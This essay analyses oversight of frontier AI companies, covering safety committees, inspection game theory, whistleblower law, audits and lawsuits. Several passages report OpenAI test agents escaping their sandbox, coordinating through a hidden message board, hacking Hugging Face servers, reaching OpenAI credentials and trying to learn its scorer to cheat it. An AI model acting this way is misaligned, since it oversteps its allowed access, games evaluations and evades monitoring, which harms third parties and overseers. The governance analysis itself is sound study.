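In October 2025, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (*OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, The Philadelphia Inquirer). Some evidence emerged in May 2026, when Kolter, who chairs the SSC, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, the committee had delayed a model by asking for more data before its final review. He also said nobody had pushed back.

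Kolter's account fits an approval right better than a mere power to halt, since a question can delay a release only if the company waits for the answer. It also shows that the committee has used its power, whereas outsiders don't know whether Anthropic's board or DeepMind's councils have used theirs. But Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, points out that the public doesn't know when or why the committee asked for the delays. The lack of resistance could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays that did the company little harm.

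Constantin reports that OpenAI presented its August 2026 training pause as the company's own decision. The committee may have encouraged the pause, but the episode is evidence about OpenAI's management, not about the committee's veto.

A veto over releases would not have prevented the incident that led to the pause, because the models involved had not been released. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On June 27, staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. After the models crashed an internal server on July 4, the company repaired it and resumed testing three days later.

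The SSC's authority covers safety practices in model development as well as release, so it may have had the power to intervene. OpenAI hasn't said how far that authority extends or whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. The company has since moved towards the stricter default for training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. This rule would protect more if someone outside the project had to accept the documents.

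Even a strict default depends on who decides whether its conditions are met. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to halt development of a model with "Critical" hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28. Four days later, before updating the framework, it announced that Astra had reached that level. It described Astra's safeguards separately and could argue that this met the condition. Not For Private Gain calls the safeguards improvised. The framework assigns no outsider to settle that disagreement before work resumes.

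A reviewer also can't reject a model that nobody submits. At Musk's trial, his lawyer alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. An expert witness for Musk testified that a board could not accept such conduct if it had happened, The Mendocino Voice reports. OpenAI's framework now lets the Safety Advisory Group decide whether a model needs review when that is unclear. This helps if the group hears about the model and the chief executive respects its decision.

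### An agency inside the company

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) proposes giving internal safety teams some of the protections that the Federal Reserve has. The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, a president can remove them only for cause, and the Fed funds itself from interest on government securities. A president therefore can't simply order the Fed to stimulate the economy before an election.

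Caputo worries mainly about how advice reaches OpenAI's board. The chief executive appoints the Safety Advisory Group, and the board relies on that group to know when to overrule him. If the staff who test models see a danger and the group disagrees, the group can recommend doing nothing. Caputo wants the board to ratify these appointments, and he wants both the group and the testing team to be protected from dismissal. He also wants the company to set aside money for their work that doesn't depend on its growth, and the safety teams to report directly to the board.

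The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses the most serious risks, in July 2026. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whoever is right, management could reorganise the people who supply the evidence. Under Caputo's proposal, management would probably have needed the board's agreement to do so.

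The proposal would do more to improve the group's advice than to increase its power. The chief executive couldn't dismiss the group, but he could still ignore its advice, so its independence would matter only if the board heard its warnings and acted on them. OpenAI could also require the group's approval for models above a certain threshold. That would make the group a real second reviewer, which in the earlier example would cut the share of dangerous models released from 20 percent to 4 percent and the share of safe models released from 90 percent to 81 percent.

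Caputo accepts that decisions would slow down and that money spent on review couldn't go towards useful products. He also notes that American courts have been turning against independent agencies for similar reasons, most clearly in *Seila Law v. CFPB*, in which the Supreme Court let the president dismiss the head of a consumer protection agency at will. That ruling rests on the president's constitutional powers, so it doesn't prevent a company from protecting its own reviewers.

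Long terms are harder to justify at an AI company than at a central bank. An expert on today's models may be out of date in five years, and protection against dismissal also keeps a careless reviewer in place. But OpenAI's one-year terms are too short, because a member who objects to a release may be gone within a year. A single term of three or four years would be a reasonable compromise, and a member who can't be reappointed has less reason to please whoever makes the appointments.

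The comparison with government is weakest on who can remove the protection. Congress wrote the Federal Reserve's protections into law, and a president can't repeal a law alone, but a company's board can usually repeal its own rules at its next meeting. Reviewers may not need much formal protection if the board backs them, and the board can remove that protection if it doesn't. The protection would be more secure if changing it required consent from someone outside the company, just as changing parts of OpenAI's charter requires the Foundation's consent. Caputo himself thinks companies would still need outside regulation.

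## What the overseers get to know

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but it learns about a new model mainly from the company's leaders. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, releasing a dangerous model does $5 billion of harm, and holding back a safe one costs $1 billion. Without evidence about individual models, the committee should approve them all, which makes its veto worthless. Approving everything loses an average of $500 million per model, while blocking everything loses $900 million. If evidence lets the committee block 80 percent of dangerous models but also leads it to block 10 percent of safe ones, the average loss falls to $190 million. If the same evidence arrives after launch, when half the harm has happened, the average loss is $390 million.

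If managers who want a release would call the model safe whether or not it was, the committee learns nothing from their report. A chief executive also has reasons to tell a strict board less. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said in 2024 that the board had learned from Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. Staff had thought of ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, so perhaps nobody was hiding it, but directors who don't know about a launch can't object to it.

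### How often to look

Game theorists have studied inspection since the 1960s, when some of them worked on how to check that countries were obeying arms control treaties. Suppose evading a safety rule gains a company 10 if nobody sees it and costs the company 100 if an inspector does. If the inspector checks with probability *q*, evasion earns an average of

10(1 − *q*) − 100*q*.

This is negative once *q* passes 10/110, or about 9 percent. An inspector who checks one release in ten therefore checks often enough.

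But the inspector also has to want to check. Suppose the inspector loses 1 for each check and 20 for each evasion they miss. If the company never evaded, the inspector would have no reason to keep checking, and once the checks stopped, the company would start evading. In the only stable outcome, the company evades 5 percent of the time and the inspector checks 9 percent of the time. In 1989 the political scientist George Tsebelis pointed out the odd result that a higher penalty doesn't reduce evasion. If the penalty rises from 100 to 1,000, the company evades just as often, because the inspector responds by checking only 1 percent of the time.

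The inspector does better by promising in advance to check a random tenth of all releases, even when evasion seems unlikely. The company then loses an average of 1 by evading, so it stops. The inspector's average loss falls from 1 per release to 0.1. A board could make such a promise believable by writing the schedule into an auditor's contract.

The 9 percent figure assumes that enforcers punish every evasion inspectors find. If they punish only one in four, and the company otherwise keeps its gain, inspectors must check 36 percent of releases. If they punish fewer than one in eleven, even checking every release is not enough.

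A company that picks its own inspector can also choose one who is bad at detecting evasion. If the inspector checks every release but notices only 5 percent of evasions, evading still earns the company an average of 4.5. Esther Duflo and three co-authors tested a remedy for this in a 2013 study of 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Each plant normally chose and paid the firm that measured its pollution, and these auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants began to pollute less.

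Inspectors may also prefer not to look. Suppose an inspector who finds an evasion loses 30 in the quarrel that follows, while one who misses it still loses 20. The inspector then does better by not checking, however likely evasion is. An overseer in this position can avoid asking for the test results and later say truthfully that nobody mentioned a problem. Rechecking helps here too, because it makes a careless inspection risky for the inspector.

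At an AI company, information can reach the overseers through five main channels, and somebody can block each of them.

| Channel | Who sends what to whom | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Auditors on the staff tell the board whether safety procedures work | Executives who control the auditors' budget, careers or access |
| Staff reports | Employees take their concerns to directors | Managers who sit on a report, or contracts that frighten people into silence |
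| Whistleblower law | Employees take evidence to public officials or to senior people in the company | An employer willing to retaliate, or a court that reads the law narrowly |
| Outside evaluators | Researchers from other organisations report to the company and sometimes to the public | The company, by limiting access, scope or publication |
| Public disclosure | The company publishes its rules and records | The company, unless a law or a court compels it |

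### Auditors who report to the board

An internal auditor works for a company but reports to its board, and checks whether the company's procedures work. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), Jonas Schuett argued that AI companies should have such auditors for safety. These auditors could find weak practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and receive complaints from staff who don't trust their managers.

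An internal auditor would check, for example, whether every model that needed a safety review had received one, but wouldn't decide whether a model was dangerous. That check would have been useful to OpenAI's old board in 2023, when it had only second-hand evidence about GPT-4 Turbo.

Schuett lists three limitations of internal audit. It slows work down, senior managers can capture the auditors, and the auditors may lack the skill to recognise a bad practice. Lack of skill is a particular problem in AI, because anyone able to audit a frontier safety team could probably earn more by joining it. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, does not.

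Protected safety teams of the kind Caputo proposes could also keep directors informed. When he wrote in 2024, almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left since the old board's departure, and each had been a possible source of information for directors.

### Staff who speak up

Employees are probably the best source of information an overseer has. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of the cases, more than any other group. The media and industry regulators exposed 13 percent each, auditors 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose job includes catching such frauds, 7 percent.

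The sample contains only frauds that were discovered, and the same three economists later estimated that about two thirds are never discovered. It is also limited to financial fraud, which breaks the law and leaves false accounts behind, while a company that rushes its safety tests may do neither.

Of the employees whom the study could name, 82 percent alleged that their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties for speaking up. Financial rewards can encourage employees to report. In health care, where people who report fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of the cases, compared with 14 percent in industries without such rewards. No comparable reward exists for reporting an unsafe AI model, although the SEC pays people whose information leads to large penalties for misleading investors.

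OpenAI used money to discourage criticism. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing employees had to promise never to disparage the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign even though he expected to lose about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Vox then published company documents containing the terms and his signature. The fact that OpenAI never used the threat is weak evidence that it did no harm, because a threat can silence people without being carried out. The people it silenced were also unusually useful to an overseer, since someone who has just left knows a lot about the company and no longer has a manager to fear.

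OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them, unless the promise was mutual. That June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*, asking developers for an anonymous way to raise concerns with company boards, regulators and independent experts. In October, OpenAI published a policy that protects employees who take concerns to government agencies.

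Anthropic had a smaller problem of the same kind. In July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said the company wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Under Anthropic's 2025 safety policy, staff could report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Reports about the officer's conduct were to go to the board by a separate route, which matters because the officer also approves releases.

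California has since turned parts of these promises into law. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, developers may not punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the act. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates on what they have done about it, and share reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly, except any officer or director whom the report accuses.

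Under the quarterly rule, a manager can no longer lawfully keep such a report from the board. But if a launch is a week away, the report could reach the board too late. The act also covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it does not extend this protection to contractors or to an engineer in another department who discovers something alarming. And it defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Another Californian law protects any employee who reports lawbreaking, but releasing a risky model may not break a law.

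The reports go to the developer's own directors, so they don't automatically reach Anthropic's trustees. According to loops, the charter in force before the listing entitled the trustees to advance notice of some events, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The notice gives the trustees time to act, but it doesn't include the safety test results.

### The warnings before July 2026

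Some of OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble two months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and found that agents had reached the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, after which on-call staff let the test continue. Responders traced the alert to agents using the message board to move through the company's network.

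The agents then ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. On July 19 they also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's monitoring tool. By July 21, OpenAI had said publicly that one of its models had caused the Hugging Face breach. In its August report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

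The information therefore existed but stopped well below the board. OpenAI has not published when its directors or the Safety and Security Committee first heard about the message board, the June alert or the attack itself. The committee's chair is entitled to everything the directors regularly receive, but this doesn't help if the directors haven't been told either. SB 53 would probably not have helped in May, when an employee would have struggled to argue that agents leaving each other messages posed a specific danger of mass casualties.

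The on-call staff may have made a reasonable decision given what they knew. Security teams see many alerts, and most turn out not to matter. If a company has 1,000 alerts a year and two of them matter, sending every one to a committee of part-time directors would make those two hard to spot. A narrower rule could work better, such as telling the committee within a day whenever a model under test reaches the internet without permission. That rule would have applied in May, but it is much easier to write after the incident than before it, and the next failure may look different.

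OpenAI plans to centralise and strengthen its response to incidents. Its technical report concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The company had switched off some safeguards so that the tests would show what the models could really do. That is a sensible way to measure a model, but it means the company can see least of what its models are doing when it tests the most dangerous ones.

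Disclosure after the attack went better than escalation before it. OpenAI published a detailed account within about six weeks and let outsiders examine much of the evidence. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta also said that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. Overseers at all three companies could then ask much better questions than they could have in June.

### What the outside investigators could see

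OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

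OpenAI gave the investigators generous access in some ways. It first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 records of what individual agents had done. When the investigators pointed out gaps, the company invited them back twice and provided 1,196 records chosen by a broader search. The investigators also talked at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

But OpenAI limited the scope of the investigation to June 26 through July 13, which left out the warning signs in May and the break-in to its own systems on July 19. It also excluded its response to the incident and its plans to prevent another. All seven questions were about the models, so the investigators could establish what the agents had done, but not who at OpenAI knew, when they knew, or why the tests kept running. An overseer would need those answers to decide whether to replace a manager or rewrite a procedure.

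OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR had one useful protection, an advance agreement with OpenAI that it could describe the scope and terms of its work. METR states at the top of the report that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those marked in the text. Such a statement makes secret censorship harder, because an evaluator who can't honestly make it has to leave it out, and readers will notice.

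METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It also depends on developers to invite it. In a footnote, it explains that it needs good relations with companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These considerations "impacted judgment calls" in the drafting and redaction, although METR stands by its conclusions. This is the participation constraint applied to an inspector. A developer that can refuse an investigation will accept only one it finds tolerable, so a stricter METR might have been given no access.

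The investigators also had far too much material to read. They relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. They would need deep access, and a full investigation could take weeks or months.

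Accounting offers a partial solution to the problem of who invites the investigators. Since 2002, American law has made a committee of independent directors, rather than management, responsible for hiring and paying a listed company's outside auditor. If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee hired the investigators and set their questions, managers could not exclude their own conduct from the investigation. Evaluators permanently embedded in a company would also help, because they would be present before anything went wrong. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus as accepting embedded evaluators regardless of what its competitors do. Such evaluators may become less independent as they get to know the people they evaluate, which is a reason to rotate them.

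### Secret rules and private minutes

For about three years after Anthropic first described its Long-Term Benefit Trust, outsiders could not read the agreement that governs it, so critics had to guess at the details. In 2023 the company's lawyers published a summary in which they called the trust "a kind of modest experiment", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

Anthropic filed its registration statement on October 26, 2026, and Rijo lists the trust agreement and the founders' agreement among its 33 exhibits. Securities law led to their release after three years of requests had failed. The filing also included the investors' rights agreement, whose secrecy had also frustrated loops. Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, as the rules allow for private information that isn't material. It withheld the revenue targets attached to Google's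 funding, so outsiders can't tell how close Anthropic is to missing one, or how much bargaining power that gives Google.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, is also based on a Delaware trust, but it publishes the trust agreement with the dates of its amendments, the latest from December 2025 (Oversight Board, 2026). Anyone can compare versions to see what has changed.

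The public can read OpenAI's undertakings to the attorneys general, but not the contract on the committee's powers or the committee's minutes. The committee's two formal requests for delay became public only through testimony at Musk's trial.

Anthropic has started to publish more than the law requires. Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report on its public benefit only every two years, and only to its shareholders. Anthropic (2026) made its *2026 Public Benefit Report* public and intends to publish one every year. The company says in the foreword that it doesn't expect readers to take its progress "on faith", but it chooses the measures and assesses itself. The trustees add a commentary at the end, which gives them a public platform if they ever want to criticise the company.

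The case for publishing the governing rules in full is strong. Staff, investors and the public can't rely on a veto if they don't know who can remove it, and companies can change their structures quietly, as xAI did. Publication also lets outsiders find drafting mistakes while there is still time to fix them. It may embarrass a company or complicate a negotiation, but Anthropic sold its shares easily three weeks after filing the trust agreement, so investors can evidently tolerate publication.

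Committee records are harder to publish. A detailed account of why a committee delayed a model could show attackers what the model can do. Directors may also write less if a plaintiff's lawyer might read the records, and staff may be less frank if they expect to be named publicly.

The Federal Reserve provides some evidence on how disclosure affects meetings. In 1993 it agreed to publish transcripts of its interest rate meetings after a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in 2008 that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat later found that less experienced members conformed more but also came better prepared, and judged that the preparation mattered more.

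Much of that conformity would probably undermine a safety committee, which depends on somebody being willing to object. The committee could keep its discussions private and still publish, after six months, how many models it had reviewed, how many it had delayed and how each member had voted. Those figures would help attackers very little and would show whether a member had ever voted no. They would not show releases that the committee stopped with a quiet question before a vote.

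## Enforcement from outside the company

Outsiders who learn that a safety committee has never voted no can complain about it, but few can sue the company. To enforce a safety commitment, an outsider needs standing, which is the legal right to sue. They must also want to sue, be able to prove a breach, and refuse whatever the company offers them to drop the case.

Suppose an outsider with standing has an 80 percent chance of wanting to sue, a 60 percent chance of proving the breach, and a 70 percent chance of turning down the company's offer. The company then faces a 34 percent chance of a penalty (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7). In the earlier example, with a $5 billion gain and a $10 billion penalty, the chance had to be above 50 percent, so this enforcer alone isn't enough to deter the breach. A second, independent enforcer with the same odds would raise the chance to 56 percent. In practice the chance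 could be lower, because the two might rely on the same leaked document or each might wait for the other to sue.

### Shareholders

Shareholders can sue over how a PBC's directors balance profit against the public interest only if they own at least 2 percent of its stock or, if the company is listed, the lesser of 2 percent and $2 million worth. The Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) applied this ownership requirement only to derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and the company receives any damages. Its replacement, *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023), also covers "any other type of action".

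For a very large company, those two thresholds are far apart. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, so a plaintiff would have needed about $17 billion of stock. Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation have that much, and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman may too, but none of them seems likely to sue. At Anthropic, which is listed, about 24,000 shares at the offering price are enough, and as many as 2,800 employees held at least five times that when the company went public. A listing would let many more people sue OpenAI, and Altman has called one "the most likely path" for the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

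Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust probably can't sue directors over how they balance competing interests without another shareholder's help. Its single share is far below 2 percent of the total, and the share has no obvious market value because the trustees can't sell it.

A charity that worries about AI could buy $2 million of Anthropic stock in order to sue. The Delaware Code keeps the other conditions for derivative suits, so the charity would have to own stock before the directors made the decision it disputes. It would also have to ask the board to sue first, or explain why the directors couldn't consider the request fairly. A court must approve any settlement, so Anthropic couldn't quietly pay the charity to drop the suit.

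The safe harbour for informed and disinterested decisions would make winning a suit much harder than bringing one. The balancing duty also allows an investor to sue under the same section over a delay they think sacrificed too much profit. Most people with $2 million of stock want its price to rise, so directors may have more reason to expect a suit for being too cautious than for being reckless.

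Members of the public can't sue over the balance, because the directors owe them no duty. A patient could still sue the company for her own injuries if its model helped someone attack her hospital, but only after the attack. The rule has a sensible purpose. An AI company's decisions affect nearly everyone, and if everyone affected could sue, a competitor could find a plaintiff to challenge every release.

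Investors can also sue under federal securities law if a listed company makes false claims about safety and its share price falls when the truth comes out. They don't have to meet Delaware's thresholds, and they can bring such suits against Alphabet too. The damages compensate investors, not the public, but the threat of a suit gives a company a reason to be accurate. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that a public company's incentive to be transparent could be as powerful as the other mechanisms in Anthropic's structure.

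### The agreements with the attorneys general

Delaware's attorney general supervises charities and represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit. In OpenAI's case, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have never been charities, so Delaware and California did not negotiate terms with them like those they negotiated with OpenAI.

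In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in return for commitments. California's are in a signed contract with OpenAI's nonprofit, and Delaware's attorney general secured similar ones. Not For Private Gain assessed 20 of the commitments in September 2026, including the following.

| Subject | OpenAI's commitment | Critics' assessment |
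|---|---|---|
| Control | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them | Compliant |
| Major changes | The Foundation must approve six kinds of change in writing, including a sale or a new mission | Presumed compliant |
| Safety decisions | The company's directors consider only the mission | Potentially noncompliant |
| Safety and Security Committee | It can require safeguards and halt a release | Compliant |
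| Resources | The company gives the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge | Potentially noncompliant |
| Separate directors | Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors stay off the company's board | Not yet due |
| Independent directors | Most of the company's directors have no compromising ties | Potentially noncompliant |
| Public reports | The company reports on its mission at least once a year | Not yet due |
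| Advance notice | The Foundation warns California 21 days before it consents to certain changes | Presumed compliant |

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N. Nobody can weaken the Foundation's rights without its consent, whether "by way of merger or otherwise". But the California Attorney General's memorandum allows the Foundation's own board to give up the stock.

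The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission or a reduction in its own rights. The notice period starts only once the Foundation has supplied all the important facts. The state can hire experts to review the plan and charge the Foundation for them. It can't veto the plan, but the notice period gives it time to ask a judge to intervene.

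The rule that directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions is strict but hard to enforce. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people, benefits all of humanity. A director who believes that humanity is better off with OpenAI in the lead can approve a hasty release for that reason and still obey the rule. To prove a breach, the state would need evidence that directors considered shareholders' profits, and directors rarely write such things down. Not For Private Gain cites the Hugging Face attack and other incidents as reasons to doubt compliance, but such incidents are weak evidence of what the directors were thinking.

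The Foundation may not be using its right to free resources from the company. Its board has the final say if the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, so it could demand engineers and computing power for the Safety and Security Committee, whose members all work part-time. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the company "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to deny that the nonprofit also oversees safety.

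The commitment on independent directors lets the company's board decide who counts as independent. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, but Not For Private Gain found that six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Adam D'Angelo, for example, runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. Paul Christiano's appointment that month met the commitment on separate directors.

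Of the 20 commitments, Not For Private Gain rated five as fulfilled, one as partly fulfilled and three as potentially broken. It presumed that OpenAI was keeping eight more and could not yet judge the remaining three. It campaigned against the restructuring, so its failure to find a clear breach counts in OpenAI's favour, but it had to presume compliance in eight cases because outsiders can't check. OpenAI's own account, *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), called the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today", but it was written on the day the restructuring was announced, before there was a record to judge.

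The memorandum sets no penalty for breaking it. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, which could presumably order OpenAI to comply. A late order can still get an empty board seat filled, but it does little to remedy a release, because by the time a judge rules, millions of people may have used the model and thieves may have copied it.

Only OpenAI and the state together can end the memorandum, so a future attorney general can't cancel it alone but could agree with OpenAI to loosen it. The state's promise not to object depended on OpenAI having supplied accurate information, so proof that OpenAI misled the state might reopen the deal. In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit the deal in light of evidence from Elon Musk's trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI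 Coalition* (2026).

As an elected attorney general, Bonta has reason to be tough on OpenAI because many voters worry about AI. He also has reasons to be lenient. The memorandum's first commitment keeps OpenAI's headquarters in California, and its preamble mentions thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefit to the state. OpenAI can legally press for leniency by expanding in the state or hinting that it might leave.

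### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, sued in August 2024 to enforce its charitable promises himself. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which required OpenAI to use them for a specific charitable purpose, and that OpenAI broke the trust by becoming a closed, profit-seeking business. He also alleged fraud and unjust enrichment, and accused Microsoft of helping. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office declined to join the suit because it didn't see how the case served the state's public interest (Mathew, 2025, *California attorney general declines to join Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*).

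In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI's argument that a donor has no right to enforce a charitable trust (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw). Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's Supreme Court let people with a "special interest" in a trust sue too, partly because relying on the attorney general alone was impractical. It still barred suits by the general public, to protect charities from harassment. In 2005, a California court let a donor sue over a professorship in heart and chest surgery that UCLA had not filled as agreed. Gonzalez Rogers concluded that Musk could sue as well, even though his money had passed through intermediaries.

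A donor still has to show that the gift had a specific purpose, because a gift for a charity's general purposes doesn't create a trust. Musk said he gave on condition that OpenAI stay open source and nonprofit. Michigan Public (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury the money came with no strings attached. In March 2025, when Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring, she called the existence of a trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

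The lawsuit brought out evidence that OpenAI would not have volunteered. In November 2017, Brockman wrote in his private files that he didn't want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Some of the evidence was also awkward for Musk, who had proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow", although he insisted that OpenAI remain philanthropic.

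On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). It therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit the next day and called the verdict a "calendar technicality", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

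A deadline for suing makes it harder to stop a company that abandons its promises gradually. Suppose a charity does so in ten yearly steps, a donor thinks each step does $10 million of damage, and a lawsuit costs $35 million. With a three-year limit, the donor can sue over at most three steps, or $30 million of damage, so suing is never worthwhile even though the total damage reaches $100 million. Musk similarly argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he couldn't have discovered the full extent before 2023. But deadlines also protect people who relied on the new arrangement, and by 2024 OpenAI's investors and employees had relied on it for years.

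Musk also owned a competitor, xAI. He asked the court to take up to $134 billion in gains from OpenAI and Microsoft, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and dismantle the for-profit business. A rival is hard to buy off and can afford good lawyers, but may prefer a remedy that severely weakens the company to one that makes it safer.

### California as a plaintiff, and Europe as a regulator

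On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, relying on general state law rather than the memorandum. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) explains that the Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that public nuisance law protects rights that a whole community shares.

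According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also alleges OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. If a court accepts that argument, companies will find it riskier to break voluntary promises. A company can choose not to promise any safeguards, but if it advertises safeguards it doesn't use, the state can treat the advertisement as fraud.

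OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The reply is somewhat persuasive, since Anthropic and Meta have admitted to similar incidents.

Under the memorandum, OpenAI's senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and OpenAI must supply timely information about its operations. The state still struggled to get information, and Bonta's office had to issue a subpoena in September. The office alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

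Bonta wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. The two defendants would owe a total of $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as a violation, or $5 billion if it counted each of a million misled customers. He also wants OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from them, which could matter more than the fines. Because the Foundation is a defendant, it has a stronger reason to find out what the company is doing. But the Foundation would pay any fine from money meant for charity, and its directors might lose nothing themselves.

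California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI responded to the law with a Frontier Governance Framework that is narrower than its older Preparedness Framework. Under the older document, OpenAI works with outsiders to test models and safeguards, while under the newer one it "may" seek their input. A company that can be fined for breaking its own rules has a reason to write weaker ones, unless the law also sets a minimum standard.

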